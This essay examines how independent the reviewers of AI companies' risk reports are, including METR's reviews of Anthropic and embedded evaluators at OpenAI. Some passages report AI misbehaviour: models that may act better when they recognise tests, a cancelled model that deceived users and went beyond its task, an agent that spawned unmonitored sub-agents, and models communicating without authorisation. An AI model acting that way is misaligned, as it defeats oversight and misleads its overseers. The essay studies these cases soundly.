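The first was METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). It dealt with the risk that Claude Opus 4 or 4.1 would act against people's wishes and so contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic gave METR the full report, sample data from earlier alignment tests, a draft of its own staff's review, and the internal evidence it had used to decide that Opus 4 was below a threshold for autonomy. METR also interviewed key employees and asked whether anyone had blown the whistle over the report. It sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions its verdict would depend on. Readers can see the checklist but not Anthropic's answers.

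METR agreed that the risk was low, although it thought Opus 4 might have misaligned habits of reasoning that Anthropic's tests wouldn't reveal. An earlier draft of the review listed 6 significant and 17 minor problems. The final version lists 3 and 9, largely because Anthropic had fixed many of them. The fixes improved the report, but because an outsider helped with them, the published version shows less about how well Anthropic reasons when nobody is checking.

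METR also reviewed the details that Anthropic had removed from the public version, such as how it filters training data, and thought the removals were small and reasonable. At METR's suggestion, Anthropic told readers more about the only removals that affected the verdict, which concerned how much more capable its newer models could be than earlier ones. METR still warned that its methods at the time wouldn't be reliable if a developer tried to manipulate the review.

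The second review, in March 2026, covered the same kind of risk from Claude Opus 4.6. METR again saw the unredacted report, and this time reviewed both the original and a revised version. It told readers to rely on its review of the original, which avoided the problem with the first review. METR agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible". Its main objection was that the model might recognise Anthropic's alignment tests as tests and behave better in them. METR had seen some mild misbehaviour that the tests missed, so they could have missed more.

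METR said it would have been less confident if the public hadn't already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. Anthropic didn't have that evidence when it released the model. METR's verdict therefore doesn't show whether a careful outsider would have been equally confident on release day, when a review would have been most useful.

The third review, in May 2026, was much harsher. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4.6, or a weaker model, posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. Part of its evidence was an internal survey about how people used the model. METR found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR also criticised the survey's small sample, coarse answer options and framing, and noted that METR's earlier research had found answers to similar surveys to be poorly calibrated.

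One miscounted answer can matter in a small survey because even a unanimous result doesn't rule much out. If 18% of the staff would say yes, there is still about a 5% chance that fifteen respondents would all say no (0.82 to the power of 15). If the missing answer was a yes, the survey would no longer be unanimous.

METR judged the evidence in the report inadequate and would probably have rejected the conclusion based on that evidence alone. It accepted the conclusion because its own tests of Opus 4.6 suggested that the model couldn't automate research in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported it doing so. That's a sensible way to reach a verdict, but someone who heard only that METR agreed with Anthropic would wrongly think that METR had found Anthropic's evidence adequate.

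Anthropic's report also relied heavily on unpublished evidence, including internal tests of the model's research ability and monitoring for signs of acceleration. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* explains that Anthropic had shared some of this evidence with the reviewers during other projects, and that they didn't assess whether it was right to leave it out of the report. The reviewers objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up the company's research long before it could do all of that research alone. This objection became important six months later.

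### Who controls the text

METR has been unusually frank about the compromises it makes with companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in a pilot that led to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. None of them had the right to approve the report, but each decided what METR could disclose about that company. A company could also leave without a public announcement until it had approved the disclosure of its information. Readers therefore cannot tell from the report whether a fifth company joined and left because it disliked what METR found, though nothing suggests that this happened.

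METR stands by its conclusions but acknowledged that it depends on good working relationships with companies, and that this affected how it designed the pilot and how hard it resisted redactions. It left out some unflattering claims that it couldn't solidly defend and that had little to do with its main conclusions. It also tried not to invite comparisons between companies.

Leaving out a weak claim is normally good editing. But if METR left out weak criticisms of a company and kept equally weak claims in its favor, the report could be too favorable overall even if every sentence in it were true. Readers can't check for this because they don't know what METR left out.

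Companies are even more involved in writing some of METR's shorter reviews. In September 2026, METR (2026) published a preliminary assessment of how well Claude Mythos 5.1 could do AI research. METR had access to the model, including its visible reasoning, for ten business days, but relied mainly on benchmark scores, questionnaire answers and an interview with one employee, all supplied by Anthropic. The scores covered 212 benchmarks. METR wrote the first draft, Anthropic could then edit it, and METR approved the final text. METR does disclose all this in a note on independence at the top of the assessment.

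Anthropic announced better terms for outside evaluators on October 15, 2026. It has given six METR employees equipment, desks in its offices, and access to internal tools similar to the access its own risk assessment teams have, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic is also working with the evaluators SecureBio and Accenture, and has begun talks with other organisations, including Hugging Face. Anthropic can choose these evaluators and ask them to leave, which a bank can't do with its examiners.

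EconoTimes reports that under these terms Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require METR to remove information that falls into categories of sensitive material agreed in advance. Anthropic decides what falls into those categories, so it may be able to remove the evidence readers would need to believe a finding, even though it can't block the finding itself.

Under the approach to risk assessment that METR published on October 14, its main protection is the right to tell readers whether a company has used its redaction rights and whether any finding depends significantly on what the company removed. This is a clear improvement on the pilot, in which METR mentioned removals only when it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions.

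Anthropic removed far more under the newer terms than under the older ones.

| Review | Could a company block publication? | What could it remove? | What did it remove? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot with four companies, May 2026 | No, but it could leave early | Non-public information about itself | Some supporting detail |
| Misalignment review, October 20, 2026 | Yes | Anything | Nothing |
| Acceleration assessment, November 5, 2026 | No | Non-public information | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

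The October 20 review still used the older terms. Jurkovic and colleagues made minor changes after Anthropic commented on a draft, but didn't change any conclusions. They worked only from Anthropic's internal risk report, while the November team saw some of the company's most closely guarded data, so there was much more to remove from its review. Giving reviewers better access therefore doesn't necessarily give the public better evidence.

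The veto could have done harm even though Anthropic never used it. Reviewers who know that a company can stop publication may write more gently from the start, and no record of redactions would show that.

### A finding without most of its evidence

On November 5, METR published its assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR staff worked at the company from August 12 to October 29, putting in about as much time as two and a half full-time employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about fifteen people and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free, mostly to analyse the data. Its access was extensive, but *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR couldn't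 freely use Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), most of the METR staff who worked on the assessment shared this judgement, so it apparently wasn't unanimous.

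The main published evidence is Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmark scores. Since October 2025, scores on the index have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5–2.8). Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable ways of analysing the index gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other developers' models, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggests that the index may have understated how good Anthropic's earlier models were, or that other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

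So a sceptical reader could conclude from the published figures that Anthropic had hardly sped up. METR had more evidence, but it reports that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, because the information could speed up other AI developers. METR responded with a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. In some cases it couldn't even describe clearly what was missing without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect.

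Anthropic's reason for the removals is plausible. If rapid progress is dangerous, a warning that explained how to achieve it could add to the danger. But a company that didn't care about safety would also want to hide this information from its competitors, so we can infer little about Anthropic's motives from the removals.

The larger problem is that the hidden evidence was hard to interpret. METR writes that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to combine it. When 29 teams analysed the same football data, their estimates of referee bias ranged from none to very large. The public has only one small team's interpretation of Anthropic's data, and nobody outside can find out whether a second team would have agreed.

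News reports can make such an estimate look even more certain. AP (2026) opened its story by reporting that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, according to an "independent monitoring group". That sentence leaves out the range and the fact that the estimate applies to well-specified tasks.

Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who follows AI closely, would have preferred fewer redactions but accepts them as necessary for getting the report. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), he endorses the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic. Legislators could then see the full evidence without Anthropic handing it to competitors. They would need technical advisers to interpret it, but those advisers could give the second opinion that is now missing.

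### Had Anthropic crossed its own threshold?

METR's review of what Anthropic wrote about these risks in August came out the same day. In it, METR accepted that the models Anthropic had on July 15 posed a low risk, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

The review shows what an outsider can add by reading the private version of a company's report. The public version of the August report described a significant speed-up from AI that hadn't yet reached a factor of two. According to Brinsa, the private version sounded less certain. In it, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and considered that estimate more likely to be too high than too low, but wrote that exceeding two seemed plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would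 have been more informative than "less than two".

Anthropic's public statement may have been literally correct, because 1.97 is less than 2. But METR's later estimate from the benchmark index was uncertain by far more than 0.03, and nobody could have measured the speed-up precisely enough in August to know whether it was below 2. The public report would have left readers thinking that Anthropic's speed-up was comfortably below a factor of two, when the private report suggested it was about two.

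Ajeya Cotra of METR, as quoted by Mowshowitz, went further than METR's review. After reading it alongside Anthropic's safety policy, Cotra concluded that the company seemed to have already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Five days after METR published the review, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current models. The company and its reviewers now agree that the threshold applies, but not entirely on why.

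The timing suggests that outside review may have contributed to the change but doesn't prove it. Anthropic had newer data by November, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had already made AI-driven acceleration his main concern in September.

### The case against METR

In September 2026, before most of this happened, SE Gyges argued that METR isn't a meaningful check on Anthropic. Gyges's main complaints were that METR has too few staff, that they are too close socially to people at AI companies, and that Anthropic can withdraw METR's access whenever it likes.

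METR's strongest defense of its independence is that it refuses payment from the companies it reviews. It doesn't seem to need their money. In August 2026, it announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. A company therefore can't threaten METR's income the way a factory in Gujarat could threaten an auditor's. But friendships with people at these companies could still affect its reviews. METR discloses that such ties exist, but readers have to guess how much they matter.

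More funding should ease the staff shortage, but perhaps only slowly, because few people are qualified and companies want to hire them too. The November assessment was large for the field, yet it had the equivalent of two and a half full-time people trying to understand the research of a leading AI company. A team that small has to choose a few questions and take much of what it hears on trust.

The complaint about access is the hardest to answer because METR partly conceded it in May, when it wrote that its need for good relationships had influenced its decisions. A reader's comment on the Substack version of METR's report put the problem well: "The evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation." If Anthropic ended METR's access, it would suffer some embarrassment, and more now that it has publicly promised this kind of access. But METR would lose the evidence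 that much of its work depends on.

Defenders of METR can point out that it keeps publishing findings Anthropic presumably disliked. METR reported the miscounted survey answer, called the company's evidence inadequate, and showed that a public statement was more reassuring than the private version behind it. A reviewer beholden to Anthropic could easily have left out all three.

However, METR accepted Anthropic's overall conclusion that risk was low in October 2025, in March and May 2026, and again in November. The risk may well have been low every time. The record simply doesn't include the case that would test METR's independence most, in which it tells Anthropic that a model is too dangerous to keep using. The November finding was also less awkward for Anthropic than it sounds, since Amodei had been saying much the same thing about acceleration. (It wasn't what METR's own team had expected,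 according to Mowshowitz, so they were at least willing to change their minds.)

An example with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that a model is dangerous, and a reviewer then reports that the risk is low. If the reviewer would approve 95% of safe models and 20% of dangerous ones, the reader's estimate should fall to 5% (0.04 ÷ 0.80). If the reviewer is so anxious to keep its access that it would approve 98% of safe models and 80% of dangerous ones, the estimate should fall only to 17% (0.16 ÷ 0.944). Both reviewers would report the low risk in the same words, and the reader couldn't tell them apart by their record on safe models, because they approve those at nearly the same rate.

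METR's criticisms are therefore easier to trust than its reassurances. A reviewer that wants to keep its access has little to gain from criticising the company, so it probably does so because it found a problem. But it has a reason to be reassuring whether or not it found one. Gyges is right that METR couldn't force Anthropic to do anything, but METR has made Anthropic's claims easier to judge, which is useful even though it isn't fully independent.

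### When the funding was secret

A dispute in early 2025 over FrontierMath shows why it matters that METR refuses payment and is open about its terms. FrontierMath is a set of very hard, unpublished mathematics problems that the research group Epoch AI created to test AI models. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of the problems, when earlier models had solved about 2%. Epoch disclosed only after this announcement that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and solutions.

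Epoch said its contract had stopped it from revealing OpenAI's involvement until around the o3 launch. It admitted that it should have negotiated harder for the right to tell the mathematicians who wrote the problems, some of whom hadn't known OpenAI was involved. OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train its models on the problems, and Epoch was holding back a separate set to check whether OpenAI had trained on the others.

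Nobody has shown that OpenAI cheated. When Epoch tested the version of o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025, it scored about 10%, lower than OpenAI's own result. But OpenAI may have used more computing power, and the two tests used different versions of the model and of the problem set. Such innocent explanations are hard to confirm when the company being tested owns the problems. People who had taken OpenAI's score as an independent result reasonably felt misled, even if the score was honest.

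FrontierMath measures ability rather than safety, so the stakes were mostly reputational. A similar secret arrangement for a test of dangerous capabilities would be much worse. The secrecy probably did more damage than the payment. Someone has to pay for difficult tests, and if readers had known about OpenAI's role from the start, they could have asked about the separate set of problems before believing the score.

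### Reviews of OpenAI

In September 2026, the leaders of several AI companies promised outside evaluators employee-like access to their training, testing and deployment, according to Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made his promise on September 12. On November 16, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models.

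Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of reviewers but argues that the agreements fall short of what Altman promised. Each reviewer gets access to selected resources for a particular project. METR, for example, will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date. OpenAI and METR have agreed in advance that the first phase will focus on that run, though METR can choose its own priorities within it. An employee, by contrast, could notice something strange in another project and ask about it.

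Apollo's terms deal with redactions more carefully than most. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind its conclusions, but may not request a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how each removal affects its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them.

Under a stricter rule, Apollo can't publish what employees say in conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This prevents a misunderstood casual remark from becoming a published finding. It also gives OpenAI some control over what is often the best source for a reviewer working inside the company, because the most useful thing an employee says may be something OpenAI would rather not confirm. Refusing can be slightly embarrassing for OpenAI, since Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits its conclusions.

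Goodfire is more like a contractor. It will help monitor and debug OpenAI's training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's own researchers, although it also plans to publish some findings. According to a news report cited by Mowshowitz, OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire turned it down. The refusal counts in Goodfire's favour, but a possible sale would still be a large conflict of interest if talks resumed. The work may be very useful for safety, but it shouldn't reassure outsiders in the same way as a review written for them.

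These reviews are also short. Apollo's team will be at OpenAI for four months and Transluce's for six weeks, whereas GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessment, with detailed public reports at least every three months. When a project ends, the reviewer needs the company's agreement to start another, so the pressure to stay on good terms is likely to be strongest as the reviewer writes up its findings.

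A government reviewer avoids most of these problems but still needs access. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) describes how Britain's AI Security Institute tested the safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and, after six hours of expert effort, found a way around them that worked universally. OpenAI reported that it had fixed the problem and that other outside testers had confirmed that the final version blocked every verified high-severity attack. The institute, the most independent reviewer involved, couldn't properly test that version. Transformer complains that the public had only OpenAI's word for the fix. That is a little unfair to the other testers, although OpenAI had organised their work.

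### What the rules require

Companies grant nearly all of this access voluntarily. The closest thing to a requirement is in the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to have qualified independent evaluators test their most advanced models, in addition to their own testing. They can skip the outside testing if they can show that a model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if they have looked for qualified evaluators and found none. The second exemption could become a common excuse while there are so few evaluators. Signing is also voluntary, and Meta refused, though it still has to comply with the EU's AI Act in some other way.

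California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. They must also disclose how far outside evaluators were involved in assessing each new frontier model. The law doesn't require developers to use outside evaluators. An earlier draft would have required yearly independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed the audits before passing the bill. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and due to take effect in January 2027, largely follows the Californian approach.

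These laws should still make it harder for a company to imply that outsiders have approved a model when they haven't. They offer much less protection against weak reviews, because a company that arranged a few days of testing by a friendly evaluator could truthfully report that a third party was involved.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is only a pledge to work with outside auditors or evaluators. Anthropic has responded by giving METR employee-like access. OpenAI presents its narrower agreements as meeting the same commitment, and Mowshowitz finds that plausible. If both arrangements count, the accord doesn't settle how much a reviewer must be able to see.

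Governments could change this by paying for reviewers and guaranteeing their access, so that a company could no longer end a review by removing the reviewer. Anthropic has promised a proposal on how governments might do so, covering the funding, access and independence of embedded evaluators. EconoTimes reports a target date of December 15, 2026, so as of December 5 the proposal isn't yet due. Anthropic has an interest in how strict such a system would be, and the most revealing part of the proposal will probably be who gets the final say over redactions.

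## Can a company's own safety reviewers be independent?

An AI company can end an outside reviewer's access when a contract runs out. Its own safety staff have access for as long as they work there, but the company decides their pay, promotions and whether they keep their jobs.

Internal reviewers already know things an outsider would need months to learn, such as which tests the team rushed and which engineer understands a strange result. They can also act quickly. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a monitoring system that alerts safety, security and research staff when a model seems to have broken through a critical security boundary. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity, which no outside evaluator has the power to do.

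A company's own safety reviewers are much less detached than outside ones. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) bars outside reviewers who have a financial interest in the company, or a close relative, partner or housemate there. Anyone on Anthropic's payroll would fail the financial test. In August 2026 both Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to sell shares to the public, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). A reviewer with shares could therefore lose money by delaying a release. Even people with no such stake tend to favour the side they work for, usually without realising how much.

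### Three lines, and who reports to whom

Banks and other large companies usually divide the work of controlling risk into what the Institute of Internal Auditors calls three lines. The first is the team that builds and sells the product and is responsible for the resulting risks. The second is a risk or compliance department that sets limits and challenges the first. The third is internal audit, which checks whether the other two are doing what they claim. The head of internal audit usually reports to a board committee, so that executives can't suppress a bad finding.

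Jonas Schuett argued in *Frontier AI Developers Need an Internal Audit Function* (2023) that AI companies should have a third line too. It could give directors a more accurate picture of the risks and offer whistleblowers someone to talk to. Schuett also warned that executives can capture internal auditors, and that the auditors are useful only if they can recognise bad practice.

There is little evidence that reporting to the board makes auditors more candid, and one experiment found the opposite. Norman, Rose and Rose (2010) asked 172 experienced internal auditors to assess the risk of fraud in an invented case. Those who would report to the board's audit committee gave lower assessments than those who would report to management, and felt more personally threatened by having to report a high risk. One plausible reason is that telling directors about a problem embarrasses the managers the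 auditor has to work with, while telling the managers first gives them a chance to fix it.

The auditors were reacting to a written case, so the effect could be different in a real company. But pressure from managers is common. Miller and Rittenberg (2015) surveyed nearly 500 North American heads of internal audit, and 55% said that someone had told them to leave out or change an important finding at least once. 17% said it had happened three or more times. Reporting directly to the board probably does little to protect auditors if executives still control their budget and careers.

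### Anthropic

At Anthropic, internal experts draft each risk report and ask colleagues to look for weak methods and missing evidence. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic and can appoint a majority of its directors, see the report and the internal feedback only after that decision. Their approval is needed only if Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to the risk already posed by other companies' models.

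The Responsible Scaling Officer has too many roles to serve well as a second or third line of defense. The same person approves releases, interprets the policy, oversees its implementation and receives complaints about violations, so an auditor with those duties would be checking their own work.

Anthropic partly makes up for this by promising to share the final, unredacted report with at least 200 employees, and a version with few redactions with all staff who have ordinary clearance. Many employees could therefore recognize and criticize a misleading public version. Anthropic has also used a dedicated team of internal critics, the Stress-Testing Team. For the *2025 Pilot Risk Report* (2025), this team and METR both read the redacted passages and commented on whether the redactions were appropriate, and Anthropic edited the draft in response to both reviews.

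Since April 2026 the Trust has also had the power to require an outside review of a risk report and to approve the reviewers. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the Trust hadn't required a review when Anthropic published its August report, and thinks it should at least require one for the next report. METR was already reviewing parts of these reports, so the Trust may have seen no need. However, unlike METR's reviews, one required by the Trust would not depend on Anthropic's cooperation.

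The next report may need an outside review anyway. The policy requires one when a model crosses the threshold for automated AI research and the public report omits information that a reasonable outside researcher would consider important. Anthropic said in November that it had met the part of this threshold about accelerating progress. It publishes a report every three to six months, so the next is due by mid-February 2027.

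### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft

OpenAI has something closer to a separate second line. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, published in April 2025, a Safety Advisory Group reads the test results for each important model, judges whether the safeguards are good enough and recommends what to do. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, makes the final decision and can make it without the group, which has no power to "filibuster". OpenAI's leadership also appoints the group's members for one-year terms and chooses whether to reappoint them. It could decline to reappoint a member who has opposed several launches, and outsiders might never learn why.

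The board's Safety and Security Committee can review these decisions, and the board can reverse them. When OpenAI set up the committee, its four leaders included the chief executive, Sam Altman, who would have been reviewing his own decisions (OpenAI, 2024). Altman left the committee a few months later. The computer scientist Zico Kolter now chairs it, and the OpenAI Foundation has added Paul Christiano, who has evaluated advanced models for the US government. Both know enough to challenge OpenAI's staff on technical questions, which most company directors couldn't do.

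It is less clear how many people do the underlying work. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, in July 2026. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists.

Google DeepMind and Microsoft also set capability thresholds for their models, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, but have published less about their review processes. Under Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), plans for dealing with dangerous capabilities go to internal councils. Its reports on the Gemini models also describe "assurance" tests by staff outside the development team, who tell the developers the general results but keep the test questions secret. That stops developers from training a model to pass, but the testers still work for Google.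 Under Microsoft's 2025 framework, executives make the final decision based on a staff recommendation. Unusually, the framework also places the process under the company's independent internal audit, but Microsoft hasn't published the auditors' findings.

### A cancelled launch and a missing filter

The best evidence that internal reviewers can stop a launch comes from OpenAI. On September 28, 2026, it confirmed that it wouldn't release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what it had been asked to do without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The model had done worse than its predecessor on two tests, one of staying within its authorised task and one of reporting what it had done (Kanchwala,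 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*).

OpenAI gave up the release of a model that was supposed to be much better at working without human help, according to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026). It also seems to have done more than its written rules required, because the 2025 framework has formal thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement, but not for deception. It isn't clear whether the Safety Advisory Group recommended the cancellation or executives decided on it some other way.

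It was still a fairly easy case for an internal reviewer to win. Customers don't want an assistant that lies about what it did and opens apps without permission, so the safety and sales teams had some of the same reasons to hold it back. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra only weeks earlier, so it already had a new product. It was also still dealing with the Hugging Face incident, after which it had paused some training for two weeks. That was the first time it had paused any part of its development over safety, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). A harder test would be a model that customers wanted and only the safety staff opposed releasing.

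Anthropic uses classifiers, programs that screen conversations, to block help with biological weapons. From May 2025 to April 2026, they weren't running on the platforms where contractors rate and test its models. About 50,000 people had access to these platforms and generated some 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). A setting meant only for internal use had turned off both the blocking and the record of what the classifiers would have flagged, so reviewers who checked the logs would have found nothing wrong.

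Anthropic later had a Claude model search the stored conversations, and it flagged 1,197 as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to get harmful answers. Staff read the remaining 62, plus 30 randomly chosen red-teaming conversations, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

This is reassuring about ordinary contractors but less so about a determined attacker. Anthropic itself thinks one could probably have got a job as a red-teamer at one of its vendors, where requests for dangerous information would have looked like part of the job. If 19 of the 378 red-teaming conversations (5%) had been real misuse, a random sample of 30 would have missed all of them about 20% of the time.

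Anthropic's first risk report came out in February 2026, while the filters were still off, and rated the risk from its models as very low. The people who wrote and checked it hadn't considered the contractor platforms as a source of risk. In August, Anthropic corrected the rating to low and warned that the discovery made similar undiscovered problems more likely.

Nobody seems to have hidden the gap, so greater independence from management might not have exposed it sooner. But nobody had the job of checking that the safeguards were on. Typing one forbidden question into the contractor platform would have revealed the problem in a minute. Such checks are ordinary work for a third line and don't require much expertise in AI.

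In a similar case, an Anthropic employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster, and it started other agents that ran without permission checks or monitoring. Staff found out only because one of those agents deleted a large number of jobs, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). At OpenAI, an internal team noticed as early as late May that models were communicating without authorisation, but nobody escalated it as a serious problem, according to a letter from the US congressman Greg Casar. The team had an insider's knowledge and access, but the warning still didn't reach anyone who acted on it.

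The two companies' experiences are compatible. OpenAI's staff had measured a problem in a model that was about to launch, and people were waiting for their verdict, whereas nobody at Anthropic was waiting for one on a contractor platform. Internal review probably works best shortly before a release and worst on routine systems that people assume are working. The evidence is also skewed toward successes, because the public hears about cancelled launches but usually not about objections that executives overruled. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing an embarrassing failure that outsiders were unlikely to find.

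### When Boeing's employees worked for the regulator

American aviation has gone further than AI companies by giving some employees a legal duty to the public. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) doesn't have enough engineers to check every part of a new aircraft, so it authorises certain employees of the manufacturer to do some checks on its behalf. Boeing chose and managed these employees itself under a system it adopted in 2009.

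In November 2016, while seeking approval for its 737 MAX, Boeing surveyed its own safety reviewers. Of those who answered, 39% perceived potential "undue pressure" and 29% worried about what would happen if they reported it, according to the US House transportation committee's 2020 final report. Two 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after flight-control software repeatedly pushed their noses down.

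The survey doesn't prove that pressure caused anyone to approve something unsafe. But the committee also found that several of these employees knew about a worrying simulator test and didn't tell the FAA. In the test, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to the software and considered the result catastrophic. The FAA's guidance assumed that pilots would react in about four seconds.

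In December 2020 Congress required the FAA to approve the safety reviewers chosen by makers of large aircraft, and made it illegal for supervisors to interfere with the reviewers' work. Boeing also changed who managed its reviewers. An expert panel appointed by the FAA reported in 2024 that that change had reduced the opportunities for interference and retaliation but hadn't removed them, because managers could still punish a reviewer through salary decisions and the ranking for layoffs.

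The FAA had taken back the final safety check on each new 737 MAX from Boeing. In September 2025 it began letting Boeing do some of these checks again, with the company and the agency issuing the certificates in alternate weeks. Comparing their results can show whether one is more lenient, as it can with state and federal bank examiners who take turns.

Safety staff at an American AI company who think a model is unsafe mostly have to persuade the same executives who want to launch it. Boeing's engineers could at least call a regulator with the legal power to ground the aircraft.

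### Protecting people who disagree

Employees often know about wrongdoing first, and they often suffer for reporting it. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010) studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies. Employees exposed 17% of them, and auditors exposed 10%. Of the employees whose names became public, 82% said they had been fired, pushed out or given significantly different duties as a result.

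AI companies have had similar problems. In 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper revealed that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign agreements never to criticise it, and that those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the practice after the story came out. Anthropic now promises that no such agreement will stop current or former staff from raising safety concerns in public.

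Anthropic's staff can also report breaches of its safety policy anonymously, and can choose a recipient who doesn't answer to the Responsible Scaling Officer. If the complaint is about that officer, at least one recipient must be a board member. Every quarter, the board receives an update on all reports, including those the company couldn't substantiate. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) added a way to ask informally whether something might be a breach, which should help people who are unsure and don't want to accuse a colleague. OpenAI's employees can raise concerns about its framework too, and can ask for a summary of a model's test results and the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation.

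California's 2025 law on advanced AI makes some of these protections legally binding. It forbids developers to retaliate against employees who report a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous reporting channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates on their report. But the protection covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage critical safety risks. An engineer on another team who found a problem like the classifier gap might have to rely on the company's promises or on more general whistleblower laws.

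When many people see the evidence, small differences in each person's willingness to speak up can greatly change the chance that someone does. Suppose ten of the 200 employees who read a risk report notice a serious omission. If each has a 5% chance of objecting, independently of the others, the chance that at least one will object is 40% (1 − 0.95¹⁰). If better protection raises each person's chance to 20%, it rises to 89%. But if nobody notices the omission, as seems to have happened with the contractor platforms, the chance is zero however well employees are protected.

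Most of these protections cover people who report a broken rule or an obvious danger. A safety reviewer is more likely to think that the company followed every rule and still reached the wrong conclusion, for instance by calling a risk low when it is moderate. Some people in that position leave. An Anthropic researcher announced in September 2026 that he was resigning because he thought the company and its competitors weren't developing AI responsibly, according to WDBO (2026). For those who stay, Anthropic's practice of sending internal feedback to the board and the Trust is probably more useful than a complaints procedure, because written objections reach people who don't work for the chief executive. However, the board and the Trust receive this feedback only after the chief executive has approved the report.

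## Do AI models make better reviewers than people?

A language model doesn't own shares in the company under review or have a career there to protect. Anyone can also rerun it on the same document to see whether its verdict changes, which is hard to do with a human expert. Models could therefore provide some of the consistency that human reviewers lack.

### The two-committee test with models

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) repeated the NeurIPS experiments with four models: OpenAI's o1 and o3, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The test is in an appendix to *APRES*, which is mostly about a system that rewrites scientific papers to make them clearer. Each model reviewed papers from recent machine learning conferences against a long list of criteria, then compared them in pairs, up to 20,000 times. The researchers used a rating system like the one for chess players to turn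 the comparisons into a ranking, and counted the top quarter as accepted. They ran each model twice and also compared the models with one another.

They describe a single model's decisions as remarkably stable. Models from the same company also agreed well, and many pairs from different companies disagreed less often than the human committees, which had disagreed on 23% and 26% of papers. But some of these cross-company pairs agreed less often than random decisions would. Two models that each accepted a quarter of the papers at random would disagree on 37.5% of them (2 × 0.25 × 0.75).

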